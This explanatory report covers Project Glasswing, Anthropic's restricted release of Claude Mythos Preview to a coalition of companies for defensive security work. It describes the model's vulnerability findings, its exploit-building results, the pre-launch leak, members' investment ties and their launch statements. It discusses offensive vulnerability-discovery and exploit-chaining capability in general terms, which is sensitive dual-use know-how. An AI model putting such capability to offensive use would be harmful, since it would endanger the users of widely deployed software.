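# Project Glasswing's founding coalition and its access terms

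## What is Project Glasswing, and why was access to the model restricted?

Project Glasswing is a program in which Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude AI models, gave selected organizations an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, to find and fix flaws in important software. Anthropic announced the program and the model on April 7, 2026. The organizations could use the model only for defensive work. Anthropic had finished the model, which was general-purpose and good at programming and reasoning as well as security work, but had no plan to offer it to the public. This differed from the common practice of letting a few customers try a model shortly before it goes on sale.

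Anthropic's announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), named twelve founding members, including Anthropic itself, Apple, Google and Microsoft, and said that more than 40 other organizations also had access to the model. Anthropic named the project after the glasswing butterfly, whose transparent wings let it hide in plain sight, much as a software flaw can go unnoticed for years. As of December 2026, Anthropic has stronger successors to the model, the newest of which it introduced in November in *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026). The project has become part of a wider scheme for vetted security workers, as Anthropic explained in October in *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026).

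Anthropic chose to restrict the model, though no rule required it to, and it was free to set the access terms and change them later. The system card, its report on the model's testing and safety, says the decision did not stem from the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, and that Anthropic judged those risks to be low. Anthropic had never before published a system card for a model it was keeping off general sale. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, an article on DeepLearning.AI's site, compares the restriction to a competitor's decision in 2019, when OpenAI withheld its text generator GPT-2, citing the danger of disinformation and spam. The article also says that Anthropic's caution may be justified but has elements of a publicity stunt.

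### From a flaw to an installed fix

Readers need a few security terms to understand why access was restricted, and one of the flaws that Anthropic publicized at the launch is enough to explain those terms. The flaw was in OpenBSD, a free operating system with a reputation for tight security, which runs firewalls and other critical infrastructure.

A *vulnerability* is a flaw in software that an attacker could use. The one in OpenBSD was in the code that handles network connections, and it had been there for 27 years. Anyone who could connect to a machine running OpenBSD could have crashed it remotely. Security workers call a vulnerability a *zero-day* while the program's developers don't know about it, because the developers have had no days to fix it.

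*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026) describes how Mythos Preview found this zero-day. The researchers work on Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which tests the company's models for dangerous abilities. They gave the model a program's source code on a computer cut off from the internet, asked it in a short paragraph to find a vulnerability, and left it to work. A thousand such runs on OpenBSD cost less than $20,000 in total and turned up several dozen other findings. The run that found the crash cost less than $50, though nobody could have known in advance which run would find it.

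To cause harm with a software flaw, an attacker needs an *exploit*, which is working code or a procedure that uses the flaw to make the software do something it should not allow. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped*, from the research organization Epoch AI, treats finding flaws and exploiting them as separate skills and says a cyberattack requires both. In the OpenBSD case, an exploit could at most crash the machine, though an attacker who did this repeatedly might have brought down a company's network.

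The next step is *triage*, which means checking whether a reported flaw is real and how serious it is. Anthropic first had a fresh copy of the model judge each report, then had outside professionals examine the most severe ones before anything went to the maintainers, the people who look after the software. In 198 reports they reviewed, the professionals gave the same severity rating as the model 89% of the time and came within one level of it 98% of the time. Anthropic's estimate that it held reports of thousands more serious vulnerabilities assumes that the unreviewed reports were as sound as the reviewed ones.

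*Coordinated disclosure* means telling the maintainers privately and publishing the details only after they have had time to repair the flaw. Anthropic set itself a limit of 135 days from the report. For some flaws still unrepaired in April, it published a cryptographic hash, a kind of fingerprint of a document. This let Anthropic prove later that it had the document when it published the hash, without revealing the contents early.

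A *patch* is a change to the code that removes a flaw. OpenBSD (2026) dated its patch March 25 and included a one-line warning that malformed network traffic could crash the core of the system. Plura reports in *OpenBSD 7.9*, an article for the German technology site Heise, that the patch took three lines of code and that anyone who used OpenBSD's update tool already had protection on that date, about two weeks before Anthropic told the public. Plura also doubts that anyone ever exploited the flaw.

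A patch protects only the machines it is installed on, and once it is public, attackers can study it to learn what flaw it fixed. Carlini and colleagues found that Mythos Preview could turn the public record of a repaired flaw into a working exploit without human help, a job that used to take a skilled researcher days or weeks. Installing patches has therefore become more urgent.

An attacker follows much of the same sequence but keeps the flaw secret instead of reporting it. The ability to search for vulnerabilities is therefore *dual use*, meaning that it serves both attackers and defenders. Anthropic had already discovered a Chinese state-sponsored group using Claude Code, the company's programming tool, in a campaign to break into roughly 30 organizations.

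### The other two launch examples

Anthropic presented the OpenBSD flaw together with two others, and the three differ a good deal in how dangerous they were.

One was a 16-year-old vulnerability in FFmpeg, software that many programs use to encode and decode video. Automated testing tools had run the faulty line of code five million times without catching the problem. An attacker could have used a specially made video to crash the program that played it. Carlini and colleagues did not rate the flaw as critical, and they thought it would be hard to exploit for anything beyond a crash. The case is therefore evidence of how well the model finds flaws that others miss, but it provides little evidence of how much damage the model could do.

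The Linux example was more serious. Linux runs most of the world's servers. Mythos Preview found several vulnerabilities in its kernel, the central part of the system, and combined them without human guidance. An attacker with an ordinary user account, which many people have on a shared server, could have used the combination to take complete control of the machine.

The maintainers had patched all the flaws in these examples by April 7, but fewer than 1% of the model's potential findings had a complete patch at launch. Anthropic claimed that the model had found thousands of zero-days within a few weeks, including some in every major operating system and every major web browser. Outsiders had to take Anthropic's word for the unpatched flaws, and Carlini and colleagues acknowledged that their secrecy made some claims difficult to verify.

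### The leak of March 2026

The public learned of the model earlier than Anthropic intended. On March 26, the Fortune article *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities* (Nolan, 2026) reported that a draft blog post about Claude Mythos was in a publicly searchable data store, among close to 3,000 unpublished files connected to Anthropic's blog. Anthropic closed the store to the public after Fortune contacted it, blamed the exposure on "human error" in the setup of its publishing software, and confirmed that it was testing a new model with a small group of customers.

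The draft is useful evidence about motive because Anthropic wrote it before the leak. It already contained Glasswing's central idea, which was to give organizations early access so that they had a head start in strengthening their code against AI-driven attacks. Anthropic also warned in the draft of coming models that could "exploit vulnerabilities in ways that far outpace the efforts of defenders." Its position on general release seems to have hardened afterwards. In the draft, Anthropic described the model as expensive to run and not yet ready for general release, but in April it had no plans for a general release of Mythos Preview.

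After the leak, shares in several security companies fell by between 5% and 11% because investors worried that capable AI models would reduce demand for their products (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic is giving companies, including Amazon, Apple, and Microsoft, access*). Those companies included CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, which were both founding members of Glasswing twelve days after the leak.

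Anthropic had already opened an early version of the model to its staff on February 24, after a 24-hour review. The review, the company's first of its kind, was meant to give some assurance that the model would not damage internal systems. According to the system card, the testing that followed led Anthropic to restrict the release.

### Anthropic's argument

Anthropic's case for the restriction, put together from the announcement and the documents around it, runs as follows:

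1. Mythos Preview surpasses all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities.
2. Other developers will soon have models of similar skill, and some may release them carelessly.
3. Nobody yet has safeguards good enough to put such a model on general sale without helping attackers.
4. Therefore the organizations responsible for the most important software should get the model first, and use the time to repair it.

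The model's ability to build exploits alarmed Anthropic most. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, call it one of the primary motivations for the careful rollout. The strongest evidence comes from a test on flaws in the Firefox browser that its developers had already fixed. Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's previous best model, produced a working exploit twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times. The test left out some of a real browser's protections, so the results don't measure how likely an attack on a Firefox user is to succeed. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training also asked the model to find a serious vulnerability in the evening and had a complete exploit the next morning, which suggests that building one no longer requires security expertise.

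These results compare one model with another, while the comparison with human experts rests more on Anthropic's judgment of what the model had found. Some outside evidence supports the general picture. The British government's AI Security Institute, in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, reported a step up over earlier models in a field already improving quickly. Epoch AI called the model a major advance in exploit development, although the size of its overall lead is open to dispute.

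Anthropic had not trained the model specifically to hack. According to Carlini and colleagues, the ability followed from general improvements in coding, reasoning and working without supervision. Every large AI developer is pursuing the same improvements, so the ability is unlikely to stay with one company. The newsletter Platformer drew this conclusion in *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*, where Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, guessed that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, would catch up at finding bugs in about six months. Anthropic estimated in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that many other companies would have comparable models within 6 to 12 months of June. By either estimate, withholding Mythos Preview could delay the spread of this ability by only months.

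In April Anthropic said it needed better ways to detect and block a model's most dangerous outputs, and that it would try them first on a less capable model. On June 2 it wrote that it had not yet built robust enough safeguards and that, to its knowledge, no other developer had either. Dual use makes this hard, because a filter has to stop attackers without blocking defenders, and both may ask for nearly the same thing.

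Yet only a week later Anthropic put a model of the same class on general sale (*Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, 2026). The public version, Fable 5, had safeguards that pass queries on some topics to a weaker model. Anthropic admitted that it had tuned them conservatively and that they would sometimes catch harmless requests, so it had settled for a strong filter without finding one that was also precise. Glasswing members received the version with some safeguards lifted.

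Anthropic bases its argument for giving defenders a head start partly on the history of *fuzzers*, programs that feed software huge amounts of random input to see what makes it crash. Security researchers have long used them. When fuzzers first came into wide use, people worried that they would help attackers, and for a time they did. Today they are a standard defensive tool. Carlini and colleagues expect language models to follow the same path and favor defenders in the long run. Before then, they expect a rough period in which attackers could gain the advantage if AI companies release models carelessly. The analogy is imperfect because a fuzzer finds crashes but a human has to write the exploit, whereas Mythos Preview can also write the exploit.

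Nobody knew in April whether a few months' lead would do lasting good. Platformer reports that Stamos described two possibilities. The hopeful one is that the number of flaws such models can find is huge but finite, so defenders who start early can fix many of them. The other is that each new model reveals kinds of flaws nobody had imagined, so the race starts again with every release.

Even on the hopeful view, a lead helps only to the extent that people use it to repair flaws, and Anthropic was finding flaws much faster than maintainers could fix them. By June it described checking, reporting and patching flaws as the bottleneck. Anthropic could not do most of that work itself, because whoever controls the code has to make the repair. It therefore looked for members whose systems make up, in its words, "a very large portion of the world's shared cyberattack surface."

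## Who were the twelve founding members?

Ten of the twelve founding members are technology companies: Anthropic itself, Apple, Google, Microsoft, the cloud provider Amazon Web Services, the chip designers Nvidia and Broadcom, the network equipment maker Cisco, and two security companies, Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike. The other two are a bank, JPMorganChase, and a nonprofit, the Linux Foundation. All twelve are headquartered in the United States.

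Anthropic did not explain each choice separately in its announcement, but most are easy to understand from what the organizations make or run.

| Founding member | What it is responsible for | How a flaw there could affect others |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The Claude models and the programming tool Claude Code | Programmers at many companies use Claude to write software |
| Amazon Web Services | Cloud computing: servers, storage and databases for rent | Many organizations run their systems on the same shared machines |
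| Apple | The operating systems of iPhones and Macs, and the Safari browser | More than a billion devices run closely related software |
| Broadcom | Networking chips, and VMware software, which divides one server into many virtual machines | An attacker who breaks out of one virtual machine may reach the others on that server |
| Cisco | Routers, switches and firewalls | An attacker who controls such a device can watch the traffic or enter the network behind it |
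| CrowdStrike | Falcon, security software on its customers' computers | Falcon has deep access to every machine it protects |
| Google | Android, the Chrome browser and Google Cloud | Other phone makers use Android, and other browsers share Chrome's code |
| JPMorganChase | Its own banking and payment systems | Other banks and businesses send money through it |
| Linux Foundation | A home for shared projects such as Linux and Kubernetes | Companies build this code into their own products |
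| Microsoft | Windows, Office and the Azure cloud | Offices, hospitals and governments around the world depend on the same programs |
| Nvidia | AI chips and the software that runs them | Most large AI data centers use the same Nvidia software |
| Palo Alto Networks | Firewalls and other security products | A firewall guards the edge of a network, so a flaw in it can let attackers in |

Apple and Microsoft each put their own operating system on a huge number of machines, so an exploit that works on one machine will often work on others running the same system. Google publishes most of Chrome's code, and Microsoft builds Edge from it, so a flaw in Chrome is often a flaw in Edge as well, and Microsoft has to send out its own update.

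Security products are a special case because they need extensive control over the computers they protect. In July 2024, a faulty CrowdStrike update crashed millions of Windows computers worldwide. The crash was an accident, but an attacker who found the right flaw in such a product might reach just as many computers. According to CrowdStrike's *Anthropic Claude Mythos Preview* (2026), the company collects a trillion events a day from customers' computers.

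Anthropic belongs in the table as both a software maker and the supplier of the model. In its February funding announcement, Anthropic (2026) cited an estimate that Claude Code was writing 4% of public code contributions on GitHub, the largest site for sharing code.

### Twelve names, eleven outside organizations

Anthropic counted itself among the twelve founding members, so only eleven were outside organizations. TechCrunch's launch report, which BusinessGhana republished as *Anthropic debuts preview of powerful new AI model Mythos*, lists twelve partner organizations because it counts Anthropic as a partner. Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) gives the correct eleven but includes them in the 40 or more organizations with access. Anthropic described those 40 as additional, so more than 50 outside organizations had access at launch.

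Anthropic calls the twelve "launch partners" and includes itself among them on the project's web page, *Claude Project Glasswing*. CrowdStrike called itself a "founding member" on launch day. Salmon (2026) adapted this to "founding security members" in *Anthropic launches Glasswing AI cyber coalition with partners*. All three terms describe organizations on the same list.

Several early reports left out Google, JPMorganChase and Nvidia. CyberScoop's *Tech giants launch AI-powered ‘Project Glasswing’ to identify critical software vulnerabilities*, Cyber Daily's *Anthropic, partners announce Project Glasswing cyber security initiative* (2026), Tarre's *Anthropic launches Project Glasswing for cyber defence* (2026) and the TechCrunch report all list the same eight outside members. None explains the omissions.

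The omission doesn't mean the three joined later. Axios named all eleven on April 7, and so did the Linux Foundation's chief executive, Zemlin (2026), in *Introducing Project Glasswing*. A second article from SecurityBrief, which published Tarre's report, also has the full list.

### JPMorganChase, the only bank

JPMorganChase is the largest bank in the United States and, as American Banker's *Anthropic frees Mythos partners to share cyber findings* points out, the only bank Anthropic named as a launch partner. The other companies on the list sell technology or run it for customers. JPMorganChase writes software mostly for its own use, so fixing its code does not directly make anyone else's computers safer.

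A successful attack on JPMorganChase would still hurt others, because the bank moves money for other banks and for businesses. It also buys many of the same products as its competitors. If its staff find a flaw in one of those products and the supplier fixes it, every customer who installs the patch benefits. American Banker describes smaller banks without access to the model as dependent on JPMorganChase and other partners for news of such flaws.

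JPMorgan Chase had complained about its suppliers before Glasswing existed. Evident's *Much ado about Mythos* describes a 2025 open letter in which Pat Opet, the bank's head of information security, told software and AI suppliers to stop putting speed ahead of security. Jamie Dimon, its chief executive, told investors on an earnings call in April that banks were fairly well protected but that not everything they rely on was, according to Constellation Research's *JPMorgan Chase, Goldman Sachs on Anthropic's Mythos, AI cyber risks*. A customer this large can put a lot of pressure on a supplier, but it still has to wait for the supplier to fix the problem.

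It is less clear why Anthropic named JPMorganChase and no other bank. Several competitors reportedly had access too, but in late April JPMorganChase was the only bank whose access Anthropic had publicly confirmed, according to Starling Insights' *Banks Scramble to Access Mythos AI* (2026).

In June Maxine Waters, the senior Democrat on the House Financial Services Committee, wrote to the heads of six large banks, including JPMorganChase. She asked what standards they had to meet to join Glasswing, beyond being a "global systemically important bank" (House Financial Services Committee Democrats, 2026). Regulators use that term for a bank whose failure could damage the world's financial system. Waters seems to have assumed that Anthropic required this status, but she cited no evidence.

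### The Linux Foundation, which sells no operating system

The Linux Foundation is a nonprofit that hosts open-source projects, whose code anyone may read, use and change. It gives developers funding, legal help and a neutral place to work together. Its projects include the Linux operating system, Kubernetes, which manages programs across large groups of servers, and PyTorch, which many AI developers use to build their models. The foundation does not sell Linux, but companies such as Red Hat and SUSE sell their own versions.

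Linux runs on servers, Android phones and Tesla cars, according to IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog's *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing aims to reshape IT cybersecurity*. The same article says an Anthropic researcher had earlier used AI to find a serious flaw that had been in the core of Linux since 2003. When the maintainers repair such a flaw, Red Hat, Google and the makers of each device have to add the patch to their own versions, so it does not reach every machine at once. But one repair can eventually protect a great many products.

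The foundation represents maintainers in Glasswing but cannot order them to do anything. Many are volunteers or work for other companies, and they decide themselves which changes to accept. Zemlin wrote that maintainers were already strained by a growing number of security reports, many written by AI, and that they should get tools like Mythos Preview for free. Anthropic also donated $2.5 million through the foundation to two open-source security initiatives, Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF.

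Much open-source software is developed outside the foundation. OpenBSD and FFmpeg, the subjects of two of Anthropic's three launch examples, are independent projects. The Apache Software Foundation is also independent, and it received a separate $1.5 million donation from Anthropic but was not a founding member.

### Investors, suppliers and rivals

Most of the eleven outside members had business ties to Anthropic in April 2026. Some had invested in the company, sold it computing power, offered its models to their customers and competed with it, all at the same time.

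Amazon, the parent company of AWS, had the closest relationship with Anthropic and had invested about $8 billion in it since 2023. *Amazon and Google have billions riding on Anthropic* (Nolan, 2026) reported that a company filing in April valued the stake at about $74 billion, more than half of it in convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can turn into shares. AWS sells Claude through its Bedrock service, where Amazon says Claude is one of the most popular model families and has more than 100,000 customers.

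On April 20, soon after the launch, Anthropic announced that Amazon was investing another $5 billion, with up to $20 billion more to follow. Anthropic promised to spend more than $100 billion on AWS technology over ten years. It was already using more than a million of Amazon's Trainium2 chips to train and run its models.

Google held about 14% of Anthropic, according to court documents cited by Nolan, and its contract capped the stake at 15%. In April it committed up to $40 billion more, with $10 billion immediately and the rest dependent on milestones. Google Cloud sells Claude and supplies Anthropic with TPUs, the AI chips that Google designs. Google also develops the Gemini models, which makes it one of Anthropic's main competitors.

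On November 18, 2025, Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic and Nvidia agreed to invest up to $10 billion, according to AllMind AI's *Anthropic IPO Preview*. Anthropic also committed $30 billion to Microsoft's Azure cloud. Part of the two companies' investment arrived in the February funding round. Microsoft sells Claude through its Foundry service, and Anthropic trains and runs its models partly on Nvidia's chips. Microsoft and Nvidia also develop their own AI models, and Microsoft has invested heavily in OpenAI.

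The three cloud companies also gave members access to Mythos Preview, through Bedrock, Google Cloud and Foundry. They presumably earned money when other members paid to use it there, but this is an inference from how cloud companies usually work. Anthropic did not publish the terms in its announcement.

Broadcom's tie is the closest in time to the launch. On April 6, the day before, Anthropic (2026) announced an agreement with Google and Broadcom for several gigawatts of computing capacity, starting in 2027. A gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. Google Cloud (2026) said part of this capacity would come through its own cloud and part from Google's chips, supplied through Broadcom. Broadcom's law firm, Sullivan & Cromwell, put the company's part at about 3.5 gigawatts in *S&C Advises Broadcom on 3.5GW TPU-Based AI Compute Collaboration* (2026). Anthropic called the agreement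 its most significant computing commitment to date but published no price.

JPMorganChase was an investor too. Anthropic named it among the significant investors in the $30 billion round of February 2026 but did not disclose the amount it invested. Cisco's venture arm had joined an earlier round in March 2025. Apple had a smaller connection, in that its programming tool Xcode lets developers use Claude.

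AI models give the security companies new products to sell but also threaten their old ones. CrowdStrike sells software that monitors AI programs on customers' networks, so it gains business when companies adopt models like Claude. On April 23 CrowdStrike (2026) launched Project QuiltWorks, which uses models from Anthropic and OpenAI to help customers find and repair flaws. A week later CrowdStrike (2026) said it was adding the publicly available Claude Opus 4.7 to its Falcon platform. QuiltWorks could not use the restricted Mythos Preview model, according to CRN's *CrowdStrike Providing Massive ‘Benefit’ To Partners With Access To Frontier AI Models*.

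Meanwhile, Anthropic had begun selling its own security tools. In February it launched Claude Code Security. According to Nolan, the worries that hit security companies' shares after the March leak had already surfaced then. On April 30 it opened Claude Security to business customers for public testing. This tool scans a customer's code for flaws and suggests patches. CrowdStrike was therefore a customer of a company that could also take business from it.

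Palo Alto Networks was in a similar position, though its interest is inferred from what it sells. It could use better models in its products, and customers who fear AI-driven attacks may buy more protection. Cisco also sells security products and could benefit in the same ways, as well as through its investment.

The Linux Foundation's ties are different because it has no shareholders and received the donation on behalf of its security projects. It also hosts MCP, a standard Anthropic created for connecting AI models to other software.

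Documents filed for Anthropic's stock market listing later clarified some of these relationships. In October, *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026) reported that Anthropic owed Amazon, Google and Microsoft at least $269 billion for computing. In November, *Amazon and Google to hold nearly 30% of Anthropic after IPO* (Technopolis News, 2026) reported that Amazon was due to own 14.7% and Google 13.7% after the listing. Amazon could have raised its share to 23.8% by converting the rest of its notes. Broadcom, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia were among a group of suppliers that agreed to buy $26 billion of non-voting stock. *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026) valued Amazon and Google's combined holdings at more than $300 billion at the listing price.

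These investments and contracts are well documented, but they don't establish that Anthropic chose the coalition's members for commercial reasons. The owners of the largest clouds would belong on almost any list of companies whose software many others depend on, and they are also among the few that can supply an AI developer with this much computing power. A list based purely on security would probably have included several of Anthropic's investors anyway. The ties do give those members a financial interest in Anthropic's success, which is relevant when they praise its model.

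### Important names not on the list

Singh noted in ProMarket, a publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, that OpenAI, Meta and Oracle were absent. OpenAI and Meta both develop large AI models, and many big companies keep their records in Oracle's databases. Elon Musk's AI company xAI was also missing. Axios reported on launch day that OpenAI was finalizing a similar model for a small set of companies, but did not give this as the reason for OpenAI's absence.

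The list also omits IBM, which owns the software company Red Hat, and Intel and AMD, whose processors run most of the world's personal computers and servers. It includes no companies from outside the United States, such as Germany's SAP, whose business software many large firms depend on, or South Korea's Samsung, one of the biggest makers of Android phones.

Some organizations that were not founding members still took part in the program or had access to the model. American Banker reported that Mozilla, which was not on the list, had used Mythos Preview to find flaws in its Firefox browser and had fixed them by April 21.

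## What did the founding members say at launch?

Eight of the eleven outside members made public statements about Glasswing when it launched. Anthropic put short endorsements on its announcement page, and six of the eight also posted about it on their own sites at about the same time.

Apple, Broadcom and Nvidia apparently made no statement. An unsigned wiki page listing the endorsements has "no public quote" beside all three names. The page is weak evidence because it misdates the launch to May, but the launch reports by Tarre, Salmon and Cyber Daily don't quote anyone from the three companies either. The companies may still have been using the model, since Anthropic said every launch partner would.

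Anthropic introduced the endorsements by writing that many partners had already used Mythos Preview for several weeks, and added, "This is what they've found." Between them, the members reported results, warned about attackers, promised to act and promoted their own products. Results take up the least space in the statements, and no member said how many flaws had been found.

| Member | Speaker and office | Use of the model by launch | Result |
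|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Web Services | Amy Herzog, chief information security officer | Tests on critical AWS code | Unspecified improvements to the code |
| Cisco | Anthony Grieco, chief security and trust officer | Tests on its own products and infrastructure | No specifics |
| CrowdStrike | Elia Zaitsev, chief technology officer; George Kurtz, chief executive | An assessment of what the model means for security | No flaws reported |
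| Google | Heather Adkins, vice president of security engineering; Michael Gerstenhaber, a vice president at Google Cloud | Offered to selected cloud customers | None reported |
| JPMorganChase | Pat Opet, chief information security officer | Evaluation still to come | None reported |
| Linux Foundation | Jim Zemlin, chief executive | None described | Secondhand praise for patches written by AI |
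| Microsoft | Igor Tsyganskiy, chief information security officer; Tom Gallagher, vice president of engineering at its Security Response Center | A benchmark test of an early version | "Substantial improvements," with no score |
| Palo Alto Networks | Lee Klarich, chief product and technology officer | A few weeks of searching for flaws | Complex flaws that older models had missed |

### Reports of results

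Klarich made the strongest claim on launch day. In the endorsement, which Tarre reproduces, Klarich said Palo Alto Networks had used the model over the past few weeks to find complex vulnerabilities that the previous generation of models missed entirely. Finding real flaws would be better evidence than a test score, but Klarich did not say how many there were, how serious they were or whose software they were in.

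Palo Alto Networks' *Defender's Guide to the Frontier AI Impact on Cybersecurity* (2026), published on April 17, claimed that the newest models had done the equivalent of a full year of penetration testing in less than three weeks. Penetration testers attack a system with its owner's permission to find ways a real attacker could get in. The guide also described the models as good at combining small flaws, and gave the example of a critical exploit built from two flaws of medium severity and one of low severity. Companies usually repair the most severe flaws first, so an attacker who can combine the others may find many of them still open.

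Palo Alto Networks' comparison with a year of testing is hard to interpret because the company did not specify whether it meant a year's work by one tester or by a whole department. It had also been testing OpenAI models, so Mythos Preview may account for only part of the result.

It is unclear when Palo Alto Networks began testing. Klarich spoke of several weeks of access before the launch, but the company wrote in its *May 2026 Update* to the guide that it began testing on April 7. It may have been counting from the formal start of the program and leaving out an earlier trial. Klarich's version fits better with Anthropic's account and with the claim of nearly three weeks' testing by April 17, only ten days after the launch.

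In Amazon Web Services' *Building AI defenses at scale*, Herzog wrote that the company had applied Mythos Preview to critical code that AI tools already review continuously. This was a demanding test because the easy flaws should already have been gone, so any new serious one would be informative. Herzog wrote only that the model had helped to identify "additional opportunities to strengthen our code," which could mean dangerous vulnerabilities or minor tidying up. Herzog also found that the model needed less guidance from engineers than earlier ones did.

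The post's many precise figures concern AWS's other security work, though a hurried reader could easily credit some of these results to the new model. AWS's existing system for analyzing security logs has cut a six-hour job to seven minutes, and in 2025 the company blocked more than 300 million malicious attempts to encrypt customers' files.

Microsoft tested an early version of the model on CTI-REALM, a public benchmark it had created. In Microsoft's *Strengthening secure software at global scale* (2026), Gallagher reported substantial improvements over earlier models. Microsoft repeated this in a second post on April 22, according to PYMNTS's *Microsoft Tests Mythos to Identify and Mitigate Vulnerabilities*. The benchmark tests detection engineering, which is the work of writing rules that detect an attack from traces in a system's records. It does not test the ability to find flaws in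 code, which led Anthropic to restrict the model, and a model could do well at the first without being much good at the second.

Microsoft's claim about how AI compares with people was also clearly weaker than Anthropic's. Anthropic placed AI above all but the most skilled humans, while Gallagher wrote that recent models, when paired with advanced security tools, were approaching the level of experienced human researchers at finding vulnerabilities. Both claims can be true, because Gallagher was describing recent models in general and did not mention exploits.

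Cisco gave the vaguest account of its results. Grieco said in the endorsement that work with "these models" had shown that the company could find and fix hardware and software flaws at a speed that used to be impossible. In a post on its site, Cisco said it had been testing its products "for some time" with the most advanced AI tools available, including Mythos Preview. Grieco called the findings "illuminating" but did not elaborate.

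JPMorganChase claimed no results. In a statement reproduced in Security Management, a publication of the security professionals' association ASIS International, Opet said the bank welcomed an opportunity to evaluate the tools "on our own terms" and promised a rigorous and independent approach to deciding how to proceed. This is the most cautious of the endorsements and arguably the most informative about the endorser's position, since it shows that the bank had not yet decided how far to take part.

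Google's public statements were mostly a notice to customers. In *Claude Mythos Preview*, Gerstenhaber (2026) announced that a select group of Google Cloud customers could use the model, but did not mention any tests on Google's own software. Adkins stressed that AI security problems affect the whole industry, according to LLMBase's *Anthropic Claude Mythos Preview Powers Project Glasswing Cybersecurity Consortium*.

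### Warnings and promises

Most of the speakers warned that attackers would soon have similar tools. Grieco expected less-skilled attackers to be able to run complex campaigns. Palo Alto Networks predicted on April 17 that models with deep security skills would be common within six months. Zaitsev went furthest, saying that the time between discovering a vulnerability and exploiting it had already shrunk from months to minutes. He offered no evidence for this figure, and in Anthropic's own example from the launch, the engineers left the model to work overnight.

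The members' agreement is weaker evidence than it may seem, because they were partly repeating Anthropic's argument. Gallagher credited Anthropic with the point that no single developer would keep this ability to itself. CrowdStrike cited its own data showing that attacks by adversaries who use AI rose 89% in one year. But that figure doesn't show how many of them used AI to find or exploit flaws rather than for other tasks, such as writing convincing scam emails.

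Microsoft made the most concrete promises. Its Security Response Center already handles thousands of vulnerability reports a year, and Gallagher expected AI to find many more vulnerabilities. The center would therefore automate more of its report checking and fix preparation, with human developers still checking that the fixes were correct. Microsoft was also building automated attack tests into its programming process so that its developers could deal with flaws while still writing the code.

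Grieco's promises were broader. He said Cisco would do everything in its power to get ahead of the problem, but customers should expect growing pressure from attackers while suppliers developed and distributed fixes, and they needed to be ready to install them. This is a useful warning from a company whose devices are in so many networks, but neither Cisco nor Microsoft set a deadline or target that anyone could check later.

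### The Linux Foundation and its overloaded maintainers

While the companies worried mainly about attackers, Zemlin also worried about whether open-source maintainers could keep up with the flaws AI was finding.

A maintainer who receives a security report has to triage it, write a fix, test it and decide how to tell users. Few people join a software project to do this work. Zemlin called it a thankless task, and the growing number of AI-written reports had made it harder. Attackers were also running more sophisticated campaigns against the shared components that other software depends on.

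Mythos Preview could easily make this worse, because it finds flaws cheaply and every real one creates more work for someone. Zemlin warned of a looming "tidal wave" of zero-days found by AI. Palo Alto Networks also expected a surge and thought open-source software would suffer most. It added that the resulting patches would themselves create a risk for anyone slow to install them.

Zemlin answered that the model could also write patches. His argument depends heavily on this, since a tool that only found flaws would add to maintainers' workload. The evidence was thin in April. Zemlin cited "early indications" that Mythos Preview and other advanced models produce usable patches, and a conversation with Greg Kroah-Hartman, a leading Linux developer. Kroah-Hartman was skeptical at first but later told Zemlin that some AI-written patches were "pretty good."

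That is a secondhand opinion about some patches from AI tools in general. It still deserves some weight, because Kroah-Hartman has reviewed many patches and started out doubtful. But even a good patch takes a maintainer's time, because someone has to read it, check that it does not break anything else and take responsibility for it. Zemlin expected AI to reduce the total burden and leave maintainers more time to improve their software. That will happen only if checking a patch takes much less time than writing one.

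Zemlin also worried that the best AI tools would become a luxury for organizations with large budgets and dedicated staff, as good security had long been. Zemlin thought that access should be evenly distributed and that any charge would put many maintainers off.

A program that admitted a little over 50 outside organizations is hard to reconcile with even distribution. Zemlin wrote that Glasswing's design would ensure free access for maintainers, but Anthropic promised less in its announcement. Interested maintainers could apply through a separate program, Claude for Open Source. In the endorsement, Zemlin looked forward to AI as a "trusted sidekick for every maintainer," though on April 7 most maintainers could not use this model. Klarich also wanted open-source owners and defenders everywhere to have such models.

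### Promotion and the rise in share prices

CrowdStrike's post is mostly advertising. The company wrote that it had evaluated the model and concluded that advanced AI becomes more powerful when combined with intelligence about attackers, a view of all of a customer's computers and very fast automatic responses, all of which CrowdStrike sells. It also listed its products and reminded readers of the fines companies could face under European AI rules due to take effect in August.

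In a separate statement, which Salmon and Cyber Daily both reproduce, Kurtz said that AI was creating the largest source of demand for security since businesses moved to the cloud. He also claimed that Anthropic had chosen CrowdStrike because more capable AI needs more security, though Anthropic did not give this reason in its announcement.

Other statements mix promotion with information. In the endorsement, Klarich first cited flaws that older models had missed, then warned of more frequent and more sophisticated attacks, and finally advised organizations everywhere to modernize their security systems. Palo Alto Networks sells such systems. The company's April 17 guide followed the same order at greater length and ended by introducing a new service, Unit 42 Frontier AI Defense.

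Herzog's post for AWS also contains all four kinds of claim. It reports the tests on AWS code, warns of a coming wave of similar models, promises to share what the company learns and tells customers what they can buy. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now offers Claude Mythos Preview (Gated Research Preview)* (2026) explains that access was limited to organizations on an approved list, so hardly any customers could use the model. Herzog instead used the announcement to promote AWS Security Agent, an automated penetration tester with a two-month free trial for new customers. Gerstenhaber likewise pointed Google's customers to the Claude models that were already on sale.

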